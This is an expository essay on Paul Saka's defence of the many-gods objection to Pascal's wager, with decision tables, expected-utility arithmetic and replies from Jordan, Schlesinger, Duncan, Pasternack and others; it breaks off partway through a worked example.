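# Paul Saka's defense of the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager

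## Pascal's wager and the objection from rival gods

Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God that does not depend on evidence that God exists. In the notes known as the *Pensées*, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) argued that belief is the better bet because the believer gains an eternity of happiness if God exists and loses only something finite if God does not. The best-known reply, the many-gods objection, is that rival gods or religions could offer an equal reward for conduct incompatible with what Pascal's God asks, in which case the wager does not favor Pascal's God. By the end of the twentieth century, a number of philosophers thought they had an answer to this objection. Paul Saka, then at the University of Houston, argued in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection* (2001) that they were wrong.

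### The wager as a calculation

The wager relies on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome of an act times its probability, summed over the outcomes. In an article for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pascal's Wager about God*, Saka illustrates it with a lottery of 100 tickets at $1 each and a single prize of $1,000. A ticket has one chance in 100 of leaving its buyer $999 better off and 99 chances in 100 of leaving the buyer $1 worse off, so its expected utility is (0.01 × $999) − (0.99 × $1) = $9. Not buying a ticket has an expected utility of $0, so a person who maximizes expected utility buys one. With ordinary prizes like this one, the odds matter a great deal. If the organizers sold 2,000 tickets for the same prize, buyers would lose an average of 50 cents per ticket, and the same person would not buy one.

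With Pascal's prize they seem not to. Pascal's text is a tangle of afterthoughts on two sheets of paper, and Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, extracts several distinct arguments from it. One compares the outcomes without using probabilities at all. Another assumes even odds that God exists, which few agnostics would grant. The argument that philosophers usually mean by "Pascal's wager" drops the assumption of even odds and lets the probability of God be any positive number *p*. Its table has two acts and two ways the world might be, with *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ standing for finite amounts of happiness:

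| | God exists (*p*) | God does not exist (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The expected utility of wagering for God is (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁). This sum is infinite, because infinity times any positive number is infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount does not change it. The expected utility of wagering against God is (*p* × *f*₂) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₃), which is finite. Even if *p* is one in a billion, the expected reward of wagering for God is infinite on this arithmetic, although a billionth of a finite reward such as a thousand dollars would be negligible. Nor does it matter if the believer leads a miserable life and the unbeliever a merry one, because any finite gap between *f*₁ and *f*₃ is too small to offset an infinite reward.

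In the canonical wager, any nonzero probability of an infinite reward makes belief in God the best choice. The wager doesn't apply to strict atheists, who put the probability at exactly zero, since infinity times zero equals zero under the usual convention. Some philosophers also exempt people who assign God an infinitesimal probability, one greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. But the wager applies to anyone who admits an ordinary chance, however slight, that God exists, including nearly all agnostics and many atheists.

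Pascal's interpreters disagree about *f*₂, the table's entry for the unbeliever's fate if God exists. Some read him as threatening infinite misery, others as threatening only a finite loss. The canonical wager works on either reading, but the arithmetic of rival gods depends on which one is used. Few people can believe something just by deciding to, so "wager for God" is commonly read as taking steps likely to lead to belief. Saka does not think the difficulty of believing at will defeats the argument. He points out that nobody becomes a doctor just by deciding to either, and that a person can join a religious community, pray, and read one side of the literature.

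### A second column for a second god

The French philosopher Denis Diderot replied to Pascal that "an Imam could reason just as well this way." An imam can draw the same table with Islam's God in place of the Christian God, enter the same infinite value, and conclude that everyone should become a Muslim. Pascal's reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to Catholicism, so a Catholic who accepts the form of the argument has no ground within it for rejecting the imam's version.

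Seen this way, the fault lies in the table's second column. "God does not exist" looks like a single possibility, but if "God" means the God of Pascal's church, the heading covers every world in which some other god exists as well as the worlds with no god at all. Pascal fills the column with finite values, and he is entitled to them only if none of those other gods hands out infinite rewards. Saka's complaint is that the two-by-two table begs the question in favor of one kind of theism. He argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a fuller table needs at least two rival gods, each of whom rewards his own worshippers without limit and punishes the other's without limit (−∞):

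| | The true God is Yahweh | The true God is Allah |
|---|---|---|
| Worship Yahweh | ∞ | −∞ |
| Worship Allah | −∞ | ∞ |

(Plenty of Jews, Christians and Muslims would say that these are two names for one God. The table needs only two conditions for salvation that nobody can meet at once, and a reader who dislikes the labels can substitute others.)

Let *p* be the probability of the first column and *q* the probability of the second. The expected utility of worshipping Yahweh is then (*p* × ∞) + (*q* × −∞), or infinity minus infinity, which is undefined rather than zero. The expected utility of worshipping Allah is undefined for the same reason. Expected utility alone therefore cannot rank the two acts, even for a person who thinks Yahweh a thousand times more likely than Allah. Without the second column, the infinite reward favors worshipping Yahweh however small *p* is, but adding that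 column makes the expected utility undefined however small *q* is.

The result is a little different if the gods do not damn anyone. Craig Duncan (2018), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, considers gods who save their own followers and merely annihilate everyone else, so a wrong choice brings only a finite loss. Christian belief and Muslim belief then both have infinite expected utility. These utilities are well defined but equal, so the calculation still gives no reason to choose Christianity over Islam.

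Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, observes that a rival god must offer an infinite reward to support the objection, since any finite reward would be outweighed by the infinite ones offered elsewhere. He suspects that Kali and Odin fail this condition. The demands of the different gods must also exclude one another. In 1966 James Cargile showed how easily gods can be multiplied by imagining, for each real number *x*, a god who likes contemplating *x* above all else. But a worshipper who doesn't know the true God's favorite number has nothing to fear if that God saves everyone whose belief is adequate in other respects. The objection therefore works only if salvation depends on the points over which the religions differ. Catholics have often held that it does, and so have some of their rivals.

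### Why the unbeliever needs a god too

So far the objection does not help people who believe in no god. Saka's table has no row for them. If we add one and assume that both gods punish unbelief forever, the unbeliever loses in both columns, while each kind of worshipper wins in one. The unbeliever does little better under Duncan's gentler gods, because the Christian and the Muslim each have some chance of an infinite reward and the unbeliever has none. An agnostic who accepts such a table cannot tell which religion to join but has a strong reason to join one of them.

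Defenders of Pascal have fallen back on generic theism, which is belief in some supreme being without commitment to a particular religion. The philosopher Jeff Jordan, one of Saka's two main opponents, has maintained that the wager at least gives us reason to be theists, even if it gives us no reason to choose one religion over another. Hájek compares the agnostic's position to that of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer one. The ass would do better to eat from either pile than from neither, and by the same reasoning the agnostic should pick a god and hope to be right.

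An obvious reply is to add a generous god who saves everybody. The unbeliever then also has a chance at the infinite reward, so belief and unbelief have equal expected utility. Duncan thinks that a defender of the wager still has a plausible answer. The unbeliever wins only if the generous god exists, while the Christian wins if either god exists, so unbelief is still the riskier bet. This answer goes beyond expected utility, but it is hard to see why anyone would choose the smaller chance of the same prize.

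What the unbeliever needs is a case in which believers lose. The skeptic-favoring god supplies it. This is a possible god who rewards those who withhold belief for lack of evidence and does not reward believers. With that god in a column of its own, Duncan's table looks like this:

| | Christian-favoring god | Muslim-favoring god | Skeptic-favoring god | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
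| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose neither | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Each row now contains one infinite reward, so as long as all three gods have some positive probability, every row has infinite expected utility and generic theism loses its advantage. The unbeliever only has to admit a nonzero chance that the skeptic-favoring god exists, not believe in it, which would be self-defeating. Duncan notes that, on a common view, only logical contradictions deserve a probability of zero. The objection turns the canonical wager's own principle against it, since Pascal asks the agnostic to act on a chance of any size.

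Saka describes a "Professor's God" who rewards humble skeptics and punishes people who take up theism out of self-interest, as the wagerer does. If the punishment is infinite, the expected utility of belief is again infinity minus infinity. David Hume suggested a similar idea in his *Dialogues*, without mentioning the wager: if a god took offense at human folly, the philosophical skeptics would have the best claim to its indulgence. Jordan traces the first use of such a god against Pascal to Leslie Stephen in 1898. J. L. Mackie and Michael Martin revived it in the twentieth century, and Saka draws on their work.

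### Which rivals count

Philosophers invented the Professor's God and nobody worships it, so a defender of Pascal may fairly ask why it should affect how a person lives. The answer depends on the version of the objection. The possibilist version counts every possible god that meets the conditions on reward and exclusion, which can include invented ones such as Cargile's number-loving deities and the Professor's God. The actualist version counts only religions that people sincerely hold.

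The possibilist version is more sweeping, since whatever act a wagerer recommends, someone can describe a god who rewards its opposite. But it requires the agnostic to give real weight to hypotheses that no one has ever found credible, and Jordan refuses to do this because they have no tradition behind them. The actualist version avoids this objection by using established religions, such as Islam in Diderot's example of the imam. Its weakness, as the previous tables showed, is that belief in some god still beats unbelief if the only actual religions in the table are theistic.

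Saka avoids this problem by considering an atheistic form of Buddhism in which those who clear their minds attain nirvana and everyone else fails to. A mind occupied with believing in God and loving God is not clear, so on this view theism prevents salvation. This Buddhism has much the same place in the table as the skeptic-favoring god, because belief in God rules out the great reward, but it does not require an invented deity. However, an ordinary agnostic whose head is full of thoughts and desires does no better on this hypothesis than a Catholic does, so it supports the meditator more than unbelievers in general. It is still enough to defeat the claim that the wager leads at least to generic theism, provided that the agnostic gives this Buddhism some chance of being true and counts nirvana as an infinite good.

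### What the 2001 article sets out to show

In an article in *Religious Studies*, Saka argues that the growing number of philosophers who try to defend the wager by undermining the many-gods objection are mistaken. After setting out the wager and the objection, he criticizes Jordan's attempt to limit legitimate religious hypotheses to traditional ones, using separate sections for arguments from epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief) and from anthropology. He then argues that George Schlesinger's appeal to the simplest religious hypothesis fails for similar reasons. Jordan and Schlesinger get most of the attention because each offers a general principle that, if it held, might remove or discount the rival gods without anyone having to refute them one at a time.

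The article ends by rejecting a mixed group of defenses by Robert Anderson, Bradley Armour-Garb, James Franklin, Joshua Golding and Nicholas Rescher. In *Betting on God* (1999), Armour-Garb agrees with Saka that simplicity will not settle which god to choose. Saka's encyclopedia article lists him with Jordan among those who fall back on generic theism. Golding holds that when an infinite value is at stake, the rational option is the one most likely to attain it.

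Franklin and Rescher defend the wager by narrowing its audience. They argue that Pascal was writing for Frenchmen of the 1600s, who saw Catholicism and unbelief as the only possibilities, so the two-by-two table was complete for them even if it is incomplete for a modern reader. Saka replies in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the French had learned about Islam from the Crusades, Greek and Roman paganism from the Renaissance, the religions of the Americas from the voyages of the 1500s, and Protestantism from several wars of religion. This seems to settle which religions Pascal's readers had heard of. Franklin can still say that they gave those religions no probability, and he may well be right about what they believed. But then the defense relies on their having dismissed foreign religions without considering them, which Saka describes as an endorsement of "rank prejudice".

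## Saka's case against excluding strange or untraditional gods

Franklin's defense works only for readers who have already dismissed every religion but one. Jeff Jordan appeals to tradition for a reason to dismiss invented gods that would hold for anybody. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Lawrence Pasternack, 2012) quotes the core of his argument from Jordan's 2006 book on the wager. Cooked-up hypotheses, Jordan's term for gods that philosophers invent to make a point, lack "the backing of a living tradition" and have not been vetted by generations of inquirers. Jordan therefore considers them "maximally implausible" and thinks a person may give them a probability of zero. He thinks hypotheses with a tradition behind them deserve some weight, because the people who examined them in the past were our epistemic peers, about as well placed to judge as we are.

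Jordan needs the probability of such a god to be exactly zero, because even a god with one chance in a trillion keeps its column in the decision table. So he has to reject the common view that only logical contradictions should be assigned a probability of zero.

### Can a possible god have no chance of existing?

Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, asks how probable a woman named Jones should consider it that she had parents. It is logically possible that she had none, but any answer short of certainty seems unreasonable, so the probability that she had no parents is set to zero. In an online debate, Jordan (2008), in *On Joining the Ranks of the Faithful*, adds that no human being should assign any probability to there being no human beings. He concludes that if a theology has nothing in its favor beyond logical possibility, one can set its probability to zero too. His 2006 book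 gives the example of a coin toss, where we consider heads and tails and properly ignore the possibility that the coin will land on its edge or stay in the air.

These examples show that some possible propositions deserve zero probability, but not that invented gods are among them. Jones has overwhelming evidence that she had parents, but nobody has comparable evidence against a god who cares about insects. There is only a lack of evidence for one. We ignore the chance that a coin will land on its edge because so little depends on it, but a person who faced eternal torment if it did would be foolish to ignore that chance. Following Roy Sorensen, Saka makes the point in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if the stakes are high enough, it seems irrational to dismiss an option that one admits is possible.

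Jordan also considers the objection that a personal probability ought to match the objective one. He answers with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so its objective probability is one or zero, yet a sensible person who doesn't know which will choose something in between. This answers the objection as stated, but Jordan needs a case in which ignorance justifies moving to zero, and here it justifies moving away from zero and one.

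Assigning zero probability to possible propositions also has a known problem. Someone who gives no chance to a coin's landing on its edge should see nothing wrong with a bet that wins nothing if the coin lands flat and loses their house if it lands on its edge. Jordan replies that only a bookmaker who knew nearly everything could exploit this weakness, and that nobody will ever meet one. This reply is less reassuring in an argument about gods, because such a being is one of the possibilities under discussion, and the bettor can lose without a bookmaker's help.

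### Every tradition was once new

Saka objects that the appeal to tradition would have required the first followers of every religion to reject their own faith. When Christianity and Islam began, no earlier generations had vetted them. By Jordan's standard, each was then a cooked-up hypothesis, so the founders of the tradition that now gives it weight violated that standard by accepting it. Pasternack makes the same objection and notes that Saka raised it in the 2001 article.

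The zero makes this worse. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a religion *R* after some new evidence *E* is

P(*R* given *E*) = P(*E* given *R*) × P(*R*) / P(*E*).

If P(*R*) starts at zero, the right-hand side is zero for any *E*. A first-century inquirer who gave Christianity zero probability because it was new could not have raised that probability by updating on the apostles' testimony, or even on seeing a miracle. Jordan could reply that the first Christians had this testimony from the outset, so Christianity never depended on bare possibility alone. This reasonably defends the first Christians, but it relies on evidence for Christianity rather than on the age of the tradition. An untraditional god would then deserve zero probability only if it also lacked evidence, and tradition would be just one kind of evidence among others.

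Pasternack, who wants to defend the wager, doubts that the vetting is worth much. He separates intellectual peers, who reason equally well, from epistemic peers, who also share a body of knowledge. Aquinas and Newton may have been equally able, but Newton knew the law of inertia, which undercuts Aquinas's argument that whatever moves must have a mover. Past generations often approved doctrines on the basis of physics and biology that we have since given up. Pasternack adds that an appeal to religious tradition is unlikely to move atheists and agnostics, whom the wager is supposed to persuade. Tradition also doesn't exclude every god that is a problem for Pascal. Origen, Clement of Alexandria and Gregory of Nyssa all favored versions of universalism, the doctrine that God saves everybody, so a universalist god passes Jordan's test.

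### Genuine options

Some defenders of Pascal limit the decision table to religions that are a "genuine option" for the person choosing, a phrase they take from William James. In the encyclopedia, Saka complains that they never clearly define the phrase, and he considers some possible readings. A religion might be a genuine option for people who would probably succeed in believing it if they tried, but Saka thinks the difficulty of believing at will has little to do with which bet is better. Or it might be a genuine option for people who don't find it bizarre or untraditional, but Saka finds it hard to distinguish that restriction from emotional prejudice.

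The worry about prejudice is serious because established religions also look bizarre to outsiders. In a 2008 review of Jordan's book, Duncan makes this point about the Christian god, who is three persons in one and took human form to sacrifice himself for human sins. Christians don't find these ideas strange because they have had centuries to get used to them, but that familiarity is hardly a reason for other people to think the ideas more probable.

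Saka's complaint about definitions is less fair to Jordan's 1998 article, which defines a closely related term. Jordan defines a "live hypothesis" as one that a person could adopt without extensively revising their other beliefs. Theism, unlike Druidism, is live for many people today. If prudence supports two alternatives about equally, a person should adopt the one that requires less revision.

This doesn't justify a probability of zero. The trouble of revising one's beliefs is finite, and by the wager's own arithmetic nothing finite counts against an infinite reward. If that trouble is used to choose between equally good bets, it may even favor the agnostic, since someone who gives a slight chance to a god who favors skeptics doesn't have to revise their beliefs at all. Duncan objects more generally that a person with any evidence for a hypothesis ought to give it a positive probability,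 and can't reduce that to zero by declaring the option dead.

### The insect god and the peer argument

The 2001 article also describes a god who punishes people in proportion to the number of insects they have killed. Saka borrowed the idea from a book by the comedian Ellen DeGeneres. Jordan groups a "cockroach god" of this kind with the other invented gods that he thinks deserve zero probability.

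Jordan's respect for epistemic peers makes it harder for him to assign such a god zero probability. If past generations of inquirers count as his peers, then philosophers working on the same questions today, including Saka, surely do too. If one of them gives the insect god a small probability, it seems Jordan should also give it some probability.

Whether this works depends on how peers should combine their opinions. Suppose Jordan's probability for the insect god is 0 and Saka's is one in a million. The simplest method is linear averaging, which multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, this gives (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.000001) = 0.0000005. If Jordan trusts his own judgment 99 times as much as Saka's, the result falls to one in a hundred million. That is still positive, and any positive probability is enough when the outcome is infinite.

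Geometric averaging multiplies the probabilities instead. With equal weights, the insect god gets √(0 × 0.000001) = 0, while the alternative, that there is no such god, gets √(1 × 0.999999), or about 0.9999995. Dividing each figure by their total, so that they add up to one, leaves the insect god at zero. It stays there however many people agree with Saka, as long as Jordan's opinion has some weight. The method is standard, and one of its advantages is that peers who receive the same new evidence get the same answer whether they update before or after averaging.

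Jordan can escape the peer argument by averaging geometrically, but a geometric average is zero if any peer assigns zero. A single strict atheist among Jordan's peers would therefore reduce the probability of Pascal's God to zero too, and the wager would fail. Jordan might answer that strict atheists are wrong to be so certain and don't count as peers on this question, but Saka can say the same of Jordan's certainty about the insect god. Jordan could instead deny that a person must move toward the view of a peer who has made a mistake, and plenty of philosophers would agree. But then an atheist may likewise refuse to move toward the views of past generations, whose judgment gives traditional religions their weight.

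Even if the peer argument succeeds, the insect god does little harm to the wager. A person kills a finite number of insects, so a proportionate punishment would most naturally be finite too. A Catholic can also avoid stepping on insects and still attend Mass. The same argument would do more damage if applied to the skeptic-favoring god. In the 2008 review, Duncan says that this god seems to him about as improbable as a traditional Christian god who saves only believers. Duncan has as good a claim as Saka to be Jordan's peer, and the skeptic-favoring god, unlike the insect god, conflicts with Christian belief.

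Duncan also gives a reason for taking such a god more seriously than one who cares about insects or cracks in the sidewalk. If the evidence for any god is indecisive, as Jordan concedes, a god who gave human beings reason might well favor those who use it and withhold belief. This isn't strong evidence, but it is more than the bare logical possibility that Jordan's rule allowed an invented god. The idea has also had some vetting, since philosophers had discussed it as a reply to Pascal for more than a century when Jordan's book appeared, though none of them worshipped such a god.

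### A traditional religion without a god

Saka's other line of attack grants Jordan the restriction to traditional religions. Buddhism is as traditional as Christianity, and in Saka's atheistic version of it, belief in God stands in the way of nirvana. With *f*₁ to *f*₇ standing for finite values, and with gentle assumptions on which a wrong choice brings no infinite punishment, the table looks like this:

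| | Christian God exists | Atheistic Buddhism is true | No god and no afterlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | ∞ | *f*₁ | *f*₂ |
| Clear the mind | *f*₃ | ∞ | *f*₄ |
| Do neither | *f*₅ | *f*₆ | *f*₇ |

If the first two columns each have any positive probability, believing in God and clearing the mind both have infinite expected utility, while doing neither has only finite expected utility.

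Jordan thinks the bottom row still leaves the wager an ecumenical use, since the wager requires people to adopt one of the actual religions. In the 2008 debate, he adds that a many-gods objection built only from actual religions offers "no comfort for the naturalist," someone who thinks nothing exists beyond the natural world.

Saka answers that this is no longer an argument for God. If atheistic Buddhism satisfies the wager as well as Catholicism does, the wager shows only that a person should be religious, and some religious people are atheists. So it doesn't support even generic theism. But Jordan is right about the naturalist, because the wager would still require an agnostic to choose a religion, even if it doesn't establish theism. To avoid that conclusion, the naturalist needs the possibility of a god who favors skeptics, so the dispute over invented gods matters even after Saka's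 point about Buddhism.

Another weakness of generic theism is that a god who saves only Christians or only Muslims would not reward someone who believes in a supreme being and nothing more specific. The generic theist gets the infinite reward only if God saves theists of every kind. Duncan grants that such a god would be less arbitrary than one who favors a single religion. But a defender of Pascal who relies on such a god gives up much of the support of scripture, and the philosophical arguments for God's existence don't show that God saves all theists and nobody else.

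Jordan draws on William James for a way to prefer theism to Buddhism. If two choices have equally good best outcomes and equally bad worst ones, he compares them on the supposition that there is no afterlife (*f*₂ and *f*₄ in the table above). He cites studies in which religious people were healthier and happier than others. In *Jordan's Jamesian Wager*, his opponent in the debate, Schellenberg (2008), replies that the studies tie these benefits to religion in general, and that the few studies of non-Western religions had the same results. Jordan compares the choice to picking a treatment for a sick child: a responsible parent picks the therapy with experimental support over one that researchers have hardly studied. That would be good advice if there were no evidence for the less-studied option, but Schellenberg says there is some, all of it pointing the same way. On this approach, the case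 for believing in God over practicing Buddhism depends on whether theists live better lives than Buddhists, rather than on Pascal's infinite reward.

### Excluding gods by the wager's own rules

Pasternack thinks that defenders of the wager concede too much when they appeal to tradition. He thinks they also endanger one of the wager's main attractions, that it works as a decision under ignorance, which a person can make without knowing the probabilities. In *The Wager as Decision under Ignorance* (2018), he also worries that some of the usual reasons for excluding invented gods apply to atheism. In his 2012 article, he tries to exclude these gods using only what a person already accepts in deciding to wager.

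Saka begins with trickster gods such as the Norse Loki, who might save one devotee and damn the next on a whim. Since choosing Loki leads to no stable result, Pasternack can only put question marks in Loki's column, and he excludes the hypothesis as badly formed. But the question marks appear in every row, including the Christian's. If Loki might save anybody on a whim, then every act has some chance of an infinite reward, which a defender of the wager has to avoid. Excluding Loki makes the table easier to use but doesn't make Loki any less possible. Pasternack's second rule excludes universalism, on the ground that betting on a god who saves everyone gains nothing. This closely resembles the reply to the generous god that Duncan considers, and it too goes beyond expected utility.

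The other two rules concern gods with peculiar demands. Pasternack's example, which he and Saka made up in conversation, is a god who saves only people who wear purple slippers indoors. Suppose first that purple slippers are the most important thing in the world. Anyone who accepted this would have to admit that their sense of value was hopelessly wrong, so they couldn't trust their judgment that eternal happiness was worth pursuing. Pasternack calls this a performative contradiction, because accepting the hypothesis undermines the reasoning that led to it. The hypothesis of a god who systematically deceives us fails for the same reason.

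Pasternack draws on Immanuel Kant for the other case, in which slippers are as trivial as they seem and the god is unjust. Kant held that practical reasoning presupposes a world in which happiness ultimately matches moral worth. If Kant is right, a person can't reason practically and also accept that the wicked enjoy eternal bliss because they wore slippers. Pasternack acknowledges that other accounts of practical reason compete with Kant's and that his own rules don't fully answer the many-gods objection.

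Pasternack's arguments raise some difficulty for anyone who invents gods freely, but they do not refute Saka's main examples. All of Pasternack's contradictions arise for a person who chooses to believe in the strange god. Saka's skeptic merely admits a small chance that the Professor's God exists, and that admission does not undermine arithmetic or the value of happiness. Pasternack also excludes gods who forbid wagering altogether, but the Professor's God can allow a person to do the calculation and remain unconvinced.

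The Kantian rule may even count against Pascal, because a god who rewards belief and excludes virtuous unbelievers doesn't distribute happiness according to moral worth either. Pasternack can reply that obeying a god who deserves worship has a moral value that wearing slippers lacks. But a god who rewards intellectual honesty seems to satisfy the rule at least as easily as one who rewards belief acquired through a bet.

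Pasternack also rules out hypotheses that forbid setting goals or thinking about the afterlife, because nobody can wager without doing both. Saka's Buddhism, which forbids a mind full of thoughts and desires, is a closer case, but the rule would exclude it only if a single episode of calculation ruined the chance of nirvana forever. Saka's description doesn't require that, so a person could work through the table today and begin to clear their mind tomorrow.

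### A different wager for each audience

Rescher and Franklin avoid these difficulties by claiming only that the wager was sound for Pascal's contemporaries. Jordan similarly conceded in 1998 that it persuades only people who share its presuppositions. This is hard to dispute as a description of who will find the argument convincing, but Saka's charge of prejudice is about whether those people were entitled to leave the other religions out.

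The philosopher Samuel Lebens took up that question in 2020. He agrees with critics such as Saka that earlier defenders had not justified ignoring unfamiliar religions, and he tries to supply that justification. Lebens imagines a Jewish Pascal named Baruch Pascalberg, who addresses Jews undecided about religious observance. For many of them, conversion to Christianity is unthinkable. They understand what it would involve, but converting would mean abandoning a community and the ancestors who made sacrifices to preserve it. Lebens argues that although they can examine every religion on equal terms in a philosophy seminar, they may be blameless or even praiseworthy for considering only Judaism when deciding how to live, unless they have overwhelming evidence for another faith.

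This is a better answer to the charge of prejudice than Franklin's, because loyalty to one's family and community can be a good reason for acting. But it isn't a reason to think that the other gods don't exist, and it doesn't change what they would do to Pascalberg's listeners if they did. A person may be blameless for leaving a column out of the table and still make the worse bet. Lebens also accepts Diderot's point about the imam, since his argument allows for a Muslim Pascal and a Christian one alongside Pascalberg, each giving different advice. He also accepts that some people's roots make every religion unthinkable, and that Pascalberg's argument doesn't apply to them.

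## Choosing the most probable god: simplicity and tie-breaking rules

Jordan wanted invented gods to have zero probability. A defender of Pascal could make the weaker claim that people may bet on the most probable god, even if every god stays in the decision table. Sensible gamblers choose this way when several bets offer the same prize, but the canonical wager's arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the more probable god, because 0.5 × ∞ = 0.001 × ∞ = ∞. Worshipping a god with an even chance of existing therefore has the same expected utility as worshipping a god with one chance in a thousand.

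### When every act has infinite expected utility

Antony Duff raised this problem in 1986, and it arises even with only one god in the table. Saka illustrates it in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy with the example of brushing one's teeth. People have some chance of going to heaven whether or not they brush, so both options have infinite expected utility. Healthier gums add nothing to an infinite sum, so there seems to be no prudential reason to brush.

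Hájek (2003) makes a similar argument with a coin toss in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.1 chance that God exists, and she decides to wager for God only if a coin lands heads. This gives her a 0.05 chance of salvation, and 0.05 × ∞ is no smaller than 0.1 × ∞. She would do just as well wagering only if a die shows six, or only if her lottery ticket wins. Even going for a beer carries a slight chance that she will end up wagering for God one day, so every act has infinite expected utility. Hájek concludes that the wager is invalid, because someone who accepts all of Pascal's premises still has no reason to wager for God rather than have the beer.

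### Breaking the tie

Schlesinger's remedy, which Hájek quotes, is to "try and increase the probability of obtaining the prospective prize." Jordan's principle N is much the same: among acts with infinite expected utility, a person should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. This tie-breaking rule excludes the coin and the beer, since both give a smaller chance of salvation than wagering outright. Hájek finds the rule plausible at first sight, but he points out that Pascal never used it, so anyone who relies on it is defending a different argument. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, add that it is unclear which acts the rule should compare. The act with the best chance might be trying to wager for God, intending to, or something else.

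When there are rival gods, an act's chance of success is the total probability of the gods who would reward it. Suppose an agnostic gives a probability of 0.02 to a god who saves only Christians, 0.01 to a god who saves only Muslims, and 0.1 to a god who saves everybody. A Christian then has a 0.12 chance of salvation, a Muslim 0.11 and an unbeliever 0.1, so the agnostic should become a Christian. If we swap the first two figures, the agnostic should become a Muslim. The rule doesn't determine which figures are right, so Diderot's imam can adopt it too.

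The rule also works badly with gods who damn people, because the expected utility of worshipping one of them is undefined rather than infinite, and the rule doesn't cover undefined utilities. If it were extended to every act with some chance of heaven, a person would have to prefer a 50% chance of heaven with a 50% chance of hell to a 40% chance of heaven with no risk of hell, which seems imprudent.

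Saka uses the term "run-off" for procedures that combine evidence and self-interest in two stages. In one version, a person uses evidence to narrow the field of gods, then chooses among the rest by self-interest. In the other, the person first chooses religion over unbelief by self-interest, then uses evidence to choose the religion. The first version is open to Saka's objection to ignoring possible gods when the stakes are high, because a god eliminated at the first stage is never weighed. The tie-breaking rule is less vulnerable, because an improbable god stays in the comparison and loses to a more probable one. But the second version fails at its first stage if the table includes a god who favors skeptics, since self-interest alone then gives no reason to prefer religion to unbelief.

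Saka also asks whether evidence can favor one religion without begging the question. Defenders of any version of the procedure have to answer this, because every version needs a source for its probabilities.

### Simplicity as evidence

In a 1989 essay, *You Bet Your Life*, William Lycan and Schlesinger tried to supply the probabilities by choosing among gods the way scientists choose among theories. Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, just as infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points on a graph, and scientists normally prefer the simplest. For Schlesinger, the God of traditional theism is the simplest candidate because one property, absolute perfection, is enough to describe him. A description of a god of limited power would also have to specify how much power he had, and a description of a god who cared about cracks in the sidewalk would have to include that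 concern.

Armour-Garb argues that this strategy fails, although he too wants to rescue the wager and offers his own solution. He describes the problem as choosing among many equally probable gods. If they really are equally probable, the tie-breaking rule can't separate them.

The comparison with science is weaker than it looks. Scientists can test a simple theory against new observations, and the past success of simple theories gives some reason to prefer them. There is no comparable record of successful predictions about gods. As with Jordan's appeal to tradition, believers may find simplicity a natural standard, but an agnostic needs a reason to think that simpler gods are more likely to exist.

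Even an agnostic who accepts the standard will find it of little help, because the wager depends on whom a god saves, and perfection doesn't settle that. A perfect being who saves everybody is at least as simple as one who saves only believers. It also isn't obvious that a perfect being who values honest doubt is more complicated than one who values faith.

Schlesinger has other grounds for favoring theism, including the principle of sufficient reason, which says that everything has an explanation. Saka replies that people who accept a form of the principle strong enough to lead to God are probably theists already, so the wager isn't addressed to them. People who reject it, he argues, have no reason to think that it makes theism more probable than atheistic Buddhism, or a personal God more probable than the remote creator of the deists.

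This dilemma overlooks agnostics who are unsure about the principle. Someone who thinks it has a 30% chance of being true may reasonably consider theism slightly more probable because of it, and under a tie-breaking rule a slight difference in probability is enough. But a god who explains why the universe exists might reward Catholics, Muslims or skeptics, so the principle doesn't make any of these gods more probable than the others.

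Saka raises similar challenges to Schlesinger's appeals to testimony and sublimity. Testimony gives gods whom people report having encountered some advantage over the Professor's God, whom no one reports having encountered. It helps much less in choosing between Christianity and Islam, since both have many witnesses. A Buddhist may find nothing more sublime than a mind free of desire.

### The case for weighing probabilities

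These replies question where the probabilities come from, but they don't show that probabilities are irrelevant. Duncan argues that they must matter by imagining an urn with a million marbles, one white and the rest black, and a free choice between two lottery tickets. The ticket called SAFE BET wins if someone draws a black marble, and LONG SHOT wins if someone draws the white one. If the prize is a million dollars, everyone should take SAFE BET. If the prize is a trillion units of happiness, the case for SAFE BET is even clearer. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected utility, but it would be absurd to be indifferent between them.

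Any repair to decision theory that favors SAFE BET over LONG SHOT will presumably also favor a more probable god over a less probable one. If a skeptic-favoring god is much less likely than the Christian one, choosing unbelief is like choosing LONG SHOT. Duncan therefore rejects what he calls the "ambitious" many-gods objection, on which any nonzero chance of a skeptic-favoring god defeats the wager.

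Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, use a similar example of two heavens. They assume that people can be happy forever but can experience only a finite amount of happiness at any moment. So they propose calculating expected utility over longer and longer periods and comparing the options in the limit, instead of multiplying by infinity.

They illustrate it with a fictional agent named Peter, who gives a probability of 0.5 to atheism, 0.2 to universalism, 0.1 each to a Platonic and a Buddhist view with long but finite afterlives, 0.03 each to Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam, and 0.01 to Christianity. The correct choice brings 10 units of happiness per period on every view. A wrong choice costs 10 units per period if Mormonism or Hinduism is true and 20 if Islam or Christianity is true, while universalism has no penalty. Atheism does best over the first 100 years. Over an endless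 afterlife, however, everything finite shrinks toward nothing by comparison, and the expected utility of choosing Islam approaches

(0.2 × 10) + (0.03 × 10) − (0.03 × 10) − (0.03 × 10) − (0.01 × 20) = 1.5 units per period.

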